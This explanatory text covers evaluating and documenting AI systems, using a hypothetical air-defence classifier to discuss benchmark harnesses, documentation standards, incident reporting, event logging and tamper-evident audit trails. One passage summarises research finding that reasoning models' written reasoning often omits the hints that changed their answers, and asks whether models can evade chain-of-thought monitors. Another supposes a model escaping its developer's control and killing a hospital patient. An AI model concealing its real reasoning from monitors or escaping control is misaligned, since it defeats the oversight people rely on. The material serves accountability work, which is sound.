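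Knowing who paid for a test helps a reader decide what to check first, though it does not show whether the result is right. For example, if the system's maker chose which cases to exclude, a reader might start by checking those cases.

### One model, two scores

The test setup can change a model's score considerably. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

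The foundation behind the benchmark explains the two setups in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had these scores at six settings for how much it reasons:

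| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the effort setting alone changes the score by up to 45 points. The model did worse with low effort than with none, but ARC Prize gives no number of runs or margin of error with these scores, so readers cannot tell whether the dip is real or due to chance. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and policy, which would help anyone repeating the work, although the test environments are semi-private.

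OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about the test setup for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness caused the model's low scores. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and the model scored 7.8 percent on it, according to The Decoder. More broadly, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair only if no company gets its own settings. It has since decided to report both results, each with a label.

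That makes sense because a buyer comparing several companies' models needs the common setup, while a customer who will run one model with its maker's software needs the adapted one. For a safety claim, testers should use the setup that will be in service. If the maker tests the drone classifier with a tracker that stores the last 30 seconds of an object's path, but the base has an older tracker that passes on single images, the maker's score does not apply to the base.

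Readers who see only one score can also misjudge which model is ahead. Faisal reports that on the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 percent to 70.3. TecStudio reported the 100 percent score, and ARC Prize's confirmation of it, without naming the setup. ARC Prize had published both scores for the earlier model on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so a careful reader could at least have found the second one.

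The effort setting can decide a ranking too. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting but ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower one. TecStudio repeated an estimate that GPT-6.2 Astra is about eight times cheaper on this index, and readers can catch the mistake only because TecStudio also printed the prices per task, $4 and $26.50, which differ by a factor of 6.6.

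Exclusions affect the ARC Prize results as well. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but the baseline for each level is the median among only the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. According to its notes, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000, so ARC Prize should explain in the notes when that limit applies.

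### Documents for datasets, models and systems

A test report covers one test of one version of a system, and nobody should change the report after the testers sign it. Makers also need to document what they built and update that documentation as the system changes.

Dataset documentation records where the examples came from, who labelled them and what is missing. At the base, it might show that the maker filmed every hostile drone at one desert range. Model documentation covers the model's training, intended uses and known limits, and might show that the classifier never trained on fixed-wing drones. System documentation adds the sensors, the alarm threshold, the operator's display and the procedures around them. It could show an assessor that the screen keeps displaying "not hostile" after the camera fails, which model documentation would not include.

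Two proposals shaped the documentation of datasets and models. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why and how people collected the data, what the data contain and who maintains them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use and report its performance separately for different groups of people and conditions.

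Other documents now use both ideas. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, uses cards as the standard way to describe them. Large AI companies now publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and cover safety tests and safeguards as well as the model. The EU's AI Act uses the word "datasheets" in its list of what a provider must document.

Voluntary documentation is often incomplete, especially on testing and limitations. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in a 2024 study and found that about 74 percent had a completed section on training, but only about 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent one on evaluation. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards the same year. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with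 7.9 percent of datasets with no downloads. More popular datasets seem to have fuller documentation, though a complete card can still contain errors.

A smaller study of medical products is more relevant here, because most models on Hugging Face are not safety-critical. Jana Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products that were already certified for sale in Europe. The documentation contained between 6.4 and 60.9 percent of the information the researchers looked for, with a median of 29.1 percent. The manufacturers may have given the certifying bodies much more information, but a hospital choosing between the products could not see it.

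The largest AI companies have not clearly improved either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic scorecard, gave companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The criteria changed between the two editions, so not all of the drop reflects a change in what companies disclose.

### What the formal documents require

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The provider must describe the system's purpose, version, hardware and design choices, the origin and labelling of its data, its expected accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the means of human oversight. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and include test logs and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Providers must keep the documentation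 for ten years after the system goes on the market, and small companies may use a simplified form.

Annex IV does not mention sample sizes, margins of error, excluded cases or who paid for a test. A provider could therefore file a signed and dated report that contains little more than "99 percent accurate". An assessor could still reject the report, but only by relying on the Act's general requirement that the file demonstrate compliance. The requirement to include *all* test reports is useful because it prohibits a provider from filing only the best of ten tests.

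The instructions for use are a separate document for the organisation that operates the system. They must include the accuracy the operator can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could lower it. The instructions for a hospital's triage software, for example, might include a warning that accuracy is lower for children under five. They also cover human oversight, maintenance and log collection. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so the maker of the air-defence classifier does not have to give the base either document unless the contract requires it.

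ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that makers can disclose about an AI system. It groups this information by context of use, system, model and dataset. Buyers can use it as a common vocabulary for requesting information, but a taxonomy does not specify how much evidence is enough. The European draft series prEN 18229, which also covers transparency, is meant to support the AI Act's requirements.

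In March 2025, NIST announced its "zero drafts" project, which aims to speed up the development of standards in the United States. NIST develops a preliminary text, or zero draft, with public comments and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The first, AI 300-1, offers templates for documenting datasets and models for the public. NIST accepted comments on it until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI (2026), and plans to revise it further before submitting it.

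NIST says its templates list fields that "should or could" appear in a document, so a maker could leave most of them blank. A year earlier, NIST asked reviewers of its *Extended Outline* (2025) which parts should be required, recommended or informative, and how to fit test information into the templates. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that the outline needed clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The objection matters especially for weapons, because even a perfect description of the air-defence model alone would omit the radar's blind spot and the operator's 33 seconds.

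NIST's second zero draft, on testing, is less advanced. NIST's *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. The draft will give organisations a general framework for planning tests around their own requirements. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models in more detail, from choosing a benchmark to running it and reporting the results. Its advice on reporting would help with cases like ARC-AGI-3, but it does not cover live trials of a physical system.

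| Document | Subject | Version and status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Technical documentation | EU law, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Taxonomy of transparency information | International Standard, 2025 |
| prEN 18229 series | Transparency, among other subjects | European drafts |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, 2026; comments closed in September |
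| NIST zero draft on testing | Framework for testing and evaluation | Outline |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of evaluations | Published February 2026 |

### Secrecy and who needs to know what

A full test report on a weapon can also help an enemy defeat it. For example, an enemy could exploit an air-defence system's poor recall at night, but the maker cannot leave that figure out because the commander needs it. Different readers therefore need different parts of the report.

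| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs | What others can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether to support the weapon's use | Its purpose, the human's role, who tested it, whether it met its requirements, the number of serious incidents | Detection ranges, weak conditions, the threshold |
| Ally | Whether to fly near the base or buy the system | How often the system mislabels the ally's own aircraft, how to signal "friendly", the tested version | Results against particular enemy drones, unless the ally will use the system |
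| Commander | When to switch it on and how to back it up | Recall and false alarms by condition, untested conditions, known failures | Source code, raw training data |
| Cleared assessor | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Everything, including raw data, failed tests and access to the system | Nothing relevant to the claims |

Allies' needs are the easiest to overlook. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The Patriot's overall accuracy was of no use to the Tornado's crew, but their commanders had good reason to ask how the battery would classify a returning British jet.

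The simplest way to serve all four is to write one complete report and base the shorter versions on it. Each shorter version should state what kind of information it leaves out, for example "results by time of day withheld". Otherwise the public may assume that an average result also applies at night. An assessor with access to the full report can then confirm that the public version is not misleading, even if the public cannot check this themselves.

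Officials can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. Before they withhold a fact, they should have to explain how an enemy could use it. They could easily do this for a detection range, but usually not for the name of the organisation that ran the tests or the fact that the maker paid for them. Overall verdicts such as "not effective" are harder to judge, because they may encourage an enemy but a legislature needs them to decide on funding. Delaying publication for a year or two, while engineers fix the fault, would often protect security and still inform the legislature.

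### Reporting incidents

Incident reports supplement test reports by recording what went wrong in use. New York and California have set deadlines for developers of the largest AI models to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days after discovery, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

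| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU aviation rules | Pilots, engineers and others, then their organisations | 72 hours for each step |

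Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models escaped its control and disabled a hospital's equipment, and that a patient died. If the danger has passed, the report is due in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. The twelve-day difference matters because other customers may be running the same model. But after three days the developer may know what happened without knowing why, and an early explanation can be wrong.

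A regulator can get most of the benefits of both early and complete reporting by asking for two reports. The AI Act lets providers send an incomplete first report and complete it later. In European aviation, organisations that find a safety risk send preliminary results of their analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. New York's 72-hour deadline is reasonable for reporting the basic facts but too short to determine the cause.

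California asks that incident reports include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not specifically ask for the model's version or settings, although an investigator would need both to reproduce the failure.

Neither state law would cover the air-defence classifier, which is far too small to count as a frontier model. The base's contract could require a first notice within 72 hours, including the version, threshold, weather and relevant event logs, and a full analysis within 30 days. The contract should also cover near misses, as aviation rules do. If the classifier labels a medical helicopter hostile and the operator refuses to fire, nobody is hurt, but operators at every other base with the same version need to know before they face the same false alarm.

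## Traceability and event logs: what a system must record

Suppose an air-defence classifier labels a medical helicopter hostile and the operator refuses to fire. Investigators can reconstruct the half-minute before the refusal from the event log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and reported, and of what its operators did. They need other records, covering the requirements, training data, tests and approvals, to find out how the maker came to build a classifier that mistakes helicopters for drones. Engineers use "traceability" for both kinds of reconstruction.

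### From the mistake back to the requirement

The log identifies the classifier as version 3.2.1. In the maker's register, investigators find that training run 118 produced this version from dataset version 7. The dataset's file lists 40,000 recordings of harmless objects, but only 12 show helicopters. There are so few because the written requirement was for a classifier that can distinguish drones from birds and light aircraft, and nobody thought of helicopters. The test team followed the requirement and did not fly any helicopters, and the engineer who signed the approval form accepted the result.

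This chain lets the maker correct the requirement as well as the model. Engineers without it might add a few hundred helicopter recordings and never notice that the requirement also omits paragliders.

Each record has to identify the next one exactly. If run 118 is recorded as using "the latest data" and the maker has since added and deleted recordings, nobody can establish which data the model was trained on. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, describes how to prevent this by giving every dataset a unique identifier and every training run an ID from which engineers can reconstruct the whole process that produced the model.

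The same records help when the maker finds the fault first. If it discovers that someone mislabelled 400 recordings of farm drones as hostile, it can list every version it trained on those recordings and warn the bases that run those versions. Without the records, it could not tell which customers were affected, so it would have to warn all of them or none.

Recital 71 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for both automatic logs and documentation of the data, training and tests. Keeping good logs therefore does not excuse a maker from keeping records of its training data.

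### One engagement in the log

The log of a single engagement at the base might record an object flying towards the base at 20 metres a second.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:00.000 | System | Runs classifier 3.2.1, model file 9f3c, threshold 0.7; radar and cameras working; daylight, clear air; clocks agree to within 200 milliseconds |
| 14:07:01.120 | Radar | Opens track 4471 at 1,040 metres |
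| 14:07:01.900 | Camera 2 | Sends image 88213 of track 4471 to the classifier |
| 14:07:02.900 | Classifier | Labels track 4471 "hostile drone" with a score of 0.91, using image 88213 |
| 14:07:03.120 | Display | Shows the alarm for track 4471 at 1,000 metres with "91 percent"; one other alarm is open |
| 14:07:09.450 | Console | Operator 12 opens the camera view of track 4471 |
| 14:07:19.800 | Console | Operator 12 approves the engagement at 666 metres |

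Labeling the object took 1.78 seconds, within the two seconds in the specification. The operator decided 16.7 seconds after the alarm, about 18 seconds before the object came too close for a safe shot. The track number links the entries, so investigators can distinguish this object from the one that triggered the other alarm.

The display needs its own log entry because the operator acts on what it shows. If the classifier produced a score of 0.91 but the display still showed the label for an earlier track, a log of the classifier alone would make the operator look careless.

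Engineers can also rerun image 88213 through the archived copy of version 3.2.1. If they get 0.91 again, the log is probably right about the model and the input. If they get 0.35, the base may have been running different software, or the log may point to the wrong image.

A log of button presses would contain nothing if the operator never responded, so the system should also write "no decision" at 14:07:38.120, when the object reaches 300 metres. The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, allows for such cases by defining an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur.

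### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." over their lifetime. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. The rule will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

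The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* quotes these three purposes in full.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires only that systems be able to record events. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the makers of a surgical robot and of a gas-network controller each have to decide for themselves.

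The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches a crowd for wanted faces. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrotechnical association, its logs must at least contain:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the results.

A similar list would suit the base, with the image that triggered each alarm in place of the input that produced each match. But even this list omits the software version and the searches that found nobody, so investigators could not tell from these entries alone why the system missed a wanted person.

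### Running as sold, within its purpose

DIN and the other national members of CEN received prEN 18229-1 for enquiry in May 2026. The draft defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", including how people specified, developed, tested, operated and retired it. The definition comes from EN 18286, JTC 21's quality-management standard.

The draft adds a narrower meaning for Article 12. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if it lets them verify that the system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

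The first row of the sample log contains most of the information needed for this check. The version, model file and threshold show whether the base was running the product it bought. The light, weather and sensor state show whether it was using the product under the conditions the maker intended. A log with only images and labels would fail the check, however many images it contained.

However, a system can pass this check and still kill someone by mistake. Suppose an unaltered version 3.2.1, in clear daylight, wrongly labels a helicopter hostile and the operator approves the shot. The authority can verify from the log that the system ran as sold and within its purpose. The system would have passed the check for all six errors in the month when the classifier mislabelled six helicopters out of ten.

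The narrow definition does help an authority decide where to look next. The authority would start with the base if the base had lowered the threshold without permission, or with the maker's tests if the system ran as sold. To investigate the death itself, it would also need records such as the image, what the screen showed and how long the operator had. A maker working only to the narrow definition might leave these out.

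### ISO/IEC 24970: what an entry contains

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies most of the technical detail. Under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, the international committee usually leads when experts already agree on an approach. The European committee then fits the result to EU law (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The European draft makes ISO/IEC 24970 a normative reference, so some or all of the international draft's content counts as part of the European requirements.

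ISO/IEC 24970 was still unpublished in the latest listings. Voting on the enquiry draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the project record at ISS, Serbia's standards body. Smith reported in June that the text had just reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a page in a European standards catalogue, still lists it as a final draft, and the German edition is still a project at DIN.

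The detailed public text is the enquiry draft of November 2025. The committee has probably changed it since, because it went to a final draft instead of straight to publication.

In the enquiry draft, ISO/IEC state that a log entry "can" include a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data themselves and a severity level. "Can" is weaker than "should", so the sample log would not breach this clause by having no severity levels. The table lists the main provisions that use "shall" or "should".

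| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of events | Consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log | – |
| Links between entries | Make it possible to trace several events together, where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk | Keep entries traceable, interpretable and intact over time |
| Inputs and outputs | Log those relevant to detecting events, often enough to manage the risk | – |
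| Time | Record the time as accurately and precisely as the type of event warrants | Timestamp entries, keep them in the order of the events and use the ISO 8601-1 date format |
| Documentation | Where applicable, justify the choice of events, the accuracy of timestamps and any limits on storage; specify what happens when the log's memory is full | – |

The provisions on time recommend timestamps but require them to be accurate. This probably means that a maker may omit timestamps but must make them accurate enough if it uses them. However, VDE lists timestamps among the things that a later clause requires logs to capture, so the full text may be stricter. A contract for the air-defence system should require a timestamp on every log entry.

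### What sets off an entry

The enquiry draft sorts the triggers for logging into three groups.

| Group | Triggers in the draft | Example at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information | The camera sends a black image |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift, records of model development for audits | A monitor detects a sandstorm, a condition in which nobody tested the classifier |
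| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | The operator overrides a label |

A confident miss might not set off any of these triggers. Suppose the classifier gives a hostile drone a score of 0.05. The software has run without an error, the image looks ordinary, and the monitor detects nothing unusual. The operator sees no alarm, so there is nothing to override. The maker can capture such misses by treating every radar track as a request and logging its label, including the 9,901 tracks a month that the classifier labels "not hostile".

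The draft covers required and recommended information in separate clauses, but VDE's summary combines them. Most of the items concern errors: the error's code, message, severity, impact and context, as well as retries, fallbacks, user warnings and recovery steps. The rest are timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

This list suits a server crash better than the helicopter case, where the software did not crash and no error code exists for a wrong label. The base also needs the user identifier in every case, but it can protect privacy by logging "operator 12" and keeping the list of names elsewhere.

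Makers decide which events to log based on risk. This makes sense because a shopping recommender and a gun need different logs, but a team that overlooked helicopters in its risk analysis will probably also fail to log anything about them. The hazards that investigators most need to reconstruct are often ones that nobody foresaw.

According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". A standard for systems that can kill should therefore set a minimum list of what to log, regardless of the results of the risk analysis. The list would cover the version and settings, every label with its input, everything the operator saw and did, and every change in the sensors' state. The AI Act already sets such a minimum for biometric searches.

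### prEN 18229-1: irreversible harm and modified systems

The European draft uses "shall" for its general principles. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and its logging must serve the three purposes in Article 12. The provider must then check the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of traceability levels to determine how much traceability the system needs.

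The first criterion in the table is whether any of the harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose an AI system overlooks a small tumour on a chest scan in March 2028, and another hospital finds it in 2030. Under the draft's rule, the logs would still exist, so the first hospital could check which version of the system read the scan and what score it gave. It could not do this if it had deleted the logs after six months.

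The provider has to estimate this period in advance, which is easier for some harms than others. Doctors know roughly how long a tumour takes to cause symptoms, but nobody knows how long a wrongly rejected benefit claimant will take to discover that an AI system made the mistake. The provider also has to weigh long retention against privacy, since a medical system's logs, for example, contain patients' data.

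The draft's contents list groups the events to log by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and helping deployers monitor the system. It also provides for continual reassessment of the events, which should help with hazards that nobody foresaw.

A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Applied to civil versions of the drone detector, the definition gives results like these:

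| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| An airport lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, within a range that the provider assessed | No, because the provider planned for it |
| The provider retrains the model on new data without having planned to | Yes, if compliance is affected |
| A prison uses the detector to identify people climbing a fence | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| Farmers near the airport buy a new type of drone | No, because the system has not changed |

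The last case may reduce performance the most, because the classifier has had no earlier data on the new drones. Monitoring after sale should cover this case, which can be detected from the log only by comparing recent scores with older ones.

A log entry can only indicate that a substantial modification may have taken place. Software can record that a new model file was loaded, but deciding whether the change affects compliance takes judgement and may require new tests. The draft's heading therefore refers to events that indicate "potential" substantial modifications.

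CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. When a standard skips the vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, so faults in the enquiry text could remain in the first edition.

### A veto and a shot 150 milliseconds apart

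Suppose operator 12 sees a red cross on the object just after approving the engagement and presses the veto button. The console logs the veto at 14:07:20.400. The gun controller, which has its own clock, logs the command to fire at 14:07:20.550, so the command appears to have been issued despite a veto 150 milliseconds earlier.

But the two clocks may differ by up to 200 milliseconds in either direction. With a recorded gap of 150 milliseconds, the command to fire could have come anywhere from 50 milliseconds before the veto to 350 milliseconds after it, so nobody can determine the order from these two entries.

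The order matters to the inquiry. If the veto came first, the system has a fault that could kill again, and every base with the same controller needs a warning. If the command came first, the operator was a fraction of a second too late, and the remedy might be a short delay between approval and firing.

In general, investigators can put two events from different clocks in order only if the recorded gap is larger than the greatest possible difference between the clocks. Extra decimal places do not help, because a clock that displays milliseconds can still be wrong by a fifth of a second. The ISO/IEC draft sensibly requires makers to justify both precision and accuracy.

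The base could keep the clocks within 10 milliseconds of each other. The true gap would then be between 140 and 160 milliseconds, so the veto would clearly have come first. However, clocks set by satellite signals may drift when an enemy jams those signals, so the log should also record the measured difference between the clocks.

A simpler remedy is for the gun controller to log when the veto arrives, using its own clock. If it records the command at 20.550 seconds and the veto at 20.580, the veto certainly reached the gun too late. Investigators would still need the transmission delay to work out when the operator pressed the button. If the signal can take up to 20 milliseconds, the operator pressed it at 20.560 or later by the gun's clock, which is also after the command.

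### A label without a reason

The sample log shows that the classifier gave image 88213 a score of 0.91, but not why. The score comes from millions of multiplications, and storing all of them would still not explain it to investigators.

Engineers have to look for the reason by experiment, which they can do if the log lets them reproduce the event. They can mask parts of the image and run the classifier again. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.2 when they cover the sky and stays at 0.9 when they cover the helicopter, the classifier was probably reacting to the background. They can then test this idea on other images.

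The log also omits the operator's reasons. Operator 12 opened the camera view for ten seconds before approving the shot, but may have spent that time looking at the other alarm. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion about roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

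This criticism applies to the base. Suppose two operators share the console and an accident happens because each assumed the other had checked the camera. Every entry in the log may be accurate, but neither operator typed in that assumption. The log could record which operator was responsible for each alarm and when they handed it over, but not what they believed, so investigators would need to interview both of them soon afterwards.

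### Written reasoning from a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but logging it may not solve the problem, because the written reasoning may not be what led to the answer. Suppose the maker adds such a model to advise the operator, and the log contains its advice: "Engage, because the object has no transponder and is heading for the barracks." An investigator could mistake these stated reasons for the actual cause of the recommendation.

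Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

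Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiment also used questions that the models could answer without much written work. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. A long calculation of a drone's flight path may therefore be better evidence than a one-line justification for a label.

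The model's written reasoning may be incomplete, but it is still worth logging because it may contain an obvious mistake, such as a wrong altitude. Investigators should test the reasons it gives. If it cites a missing transponder as a reason to engage, they can give the model the same case with a working transponder. If the model still recommends engaging, the missing transponder was probably not decisive. Some vendors provide only a summary of the reasoning, so their customers can log only that summary.

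### Storage and bandwidth

Recording everything is rarely possible. One full-HD camera at 30 images a second produces about 187 megabytes a second before compression, so four produce about 65 terabytes a day. A text log with seven 500-byte entries for each of the month's 10,020 objects takes up only about 35 megabytes in total.

| What the base keeps | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| Text entries for every object | 35 megabytes a month |
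| Compressed video from four cameras, two minutes around each of 119 alarms | 57 gigabytes a month |
| The exact image behind the first label of every object | 62 gigabytes a month |
| All compressed video, overwritten after a week | 2.4 terabytes in total |
| All uncompressed video | 1,900 terabytes a month |

The video around alarms shows a missed drone only if another alarm happened to go off at the same time, though many designers would choose it because it is small and seems to cover the important moments. The exact images take about as much storage and include every object that the classifier labelled. They also allow a faithful rerun, whereas video compression alters the pixels and may change the score. The week of video helps with drones that the radar never tracked, provided someone saves the recording before the system overwrites it.

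Limited storage is therefore a weak reason to keep a sparse log at a fixed base. Bandwidth is a harder limit, especially for vehicles and small aircraft. Sending the 62 gigabytes of images over a 10-megabit-per-second radio link would take about 14 hours, and an enemy may be jamming the link. BSI records that European Commission observers discussed this problem when JTC 21 considered an earlier proposal. They thought live transmission might be unnecessary in some situations, and a "blackbox" that stores the data until someone retrieves them might be enough.

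A fire that destroys the vehicle can also destroy its on-board recorder. A sensible compromise is to transmit the text entries live and store the images on board. If the vehicle is lost, investigators will at least have the version, the scores and the operator's decisions.

Logging can also slow the system down, as ISO/IEC acknowledge. If writing the entry adds 0.3 seconds before the label appears, a label that took 1.78 seconds now takes 2.08 and exceeds the two-second limit. The team therefore has to test the classifier with logging switched on, including with fifty drones in the air, because the entries matter most during a mass attack, which is also when the log's memory fills fastest.

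### An update that nobody recorded

To use any of these records, investigators must know which software was running. If the maker sends the base an improved model over the network but forgets to change the version number, the log will still record "3.2.1". Investigators who rerun an image on the archived version 3.2.1 will then test the wrong model and trace it to the wrong training dataset.

The difference between two versions can be large. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of numbers it correctly identified as prime or not prime fell from 84 to 51 percent. Customers could distinguish the versions by their dated names, but those who used the general name "gpt-4" moved to the new version automatically.

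An AI system's behaviour can change even when its model stays the same. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, one of which sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. A customer's log would have shown the correct model name even while the quality of some answers fell.

At the base, the remedy is simple because the model is a file on a computer there. Each time the system starts, it can calculate a short fingerprint from the file, shown as "9f3c" in the sample log (a real one would be longer). If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint changes, even if the version number does not. The log should also include fingerprints for the tracker, the camera software and the settings, since a change to any of them can alter the label.

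A customer whose model runs on a vendor's servers cannot calculate the fingerprint, but it can send the same 300 test images every day and compare the scores. If an update changes one label in 100 at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 300 labels will change. The test works well only for models that normally give the same answer to the same input, and it will probably miss an update that affects one helicopter in 10,000. For weapons and other systems that can kill, the contract should prohibit any change that the customer has not approved and logged in advance.

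## Audit trails: protecting records and having them checked

Suppose the base shoots down a medical helicopter. A technician from the maker copies the event log to a laptop and hands it to the ministry two weeks later. The log may be accurate, but the ministry cannot rely on it, because the maker had a reason to change it and two weeks to do so.

The log can serve as an audit trail only if it is complete and nobody has altered it since the system wrote it. The base also has to record who held each copy and when, known as the chain of custody. It has to keep the log for as long as a dispute may last, and someone independent must be able to read it. The draft ISO/IEC logging standard defines auditability as the "capability of collecting and making available necessary evidential information" for an audit, and has a separate clause on access by third parties.

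### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function produces the fingerprint that identifies the base's model file, and it can also protect a log. In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint after it.

A simplified version with two-digit fingerprints multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10 (0 for the first entry), adds the number in the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint.

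| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier's score: 91 percent | 10 × 0 + 91 = 91 | 91 |
| 2. Distance at the alarm: 1,000 metres | 10 × 91 + 1,000 = 1,910 | 67 |
| 3. Distance at the operator's approval: 666 metres | 10 × 67 + 666 = 1,336 | 75 |

Someone at the maker might change the score from 91 to 35 to make it look as if the classifier had labelled the helicopter harmless. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 35 for the first fingerprint, but the log still shows 91, which exposes the edit. A more careful forger would recalculate the whole chain as 35, 89, 4, which contains no mistakes. The auditor can detect this forgery only if someone outside the maker's control kept the original last fingerprint, 75.

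Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Without the third entry, which records the operator's approval, the chain runs 91, 67 and is still valid. Again, only someone who holds the 75 or a later entry can tell that anything is missing.

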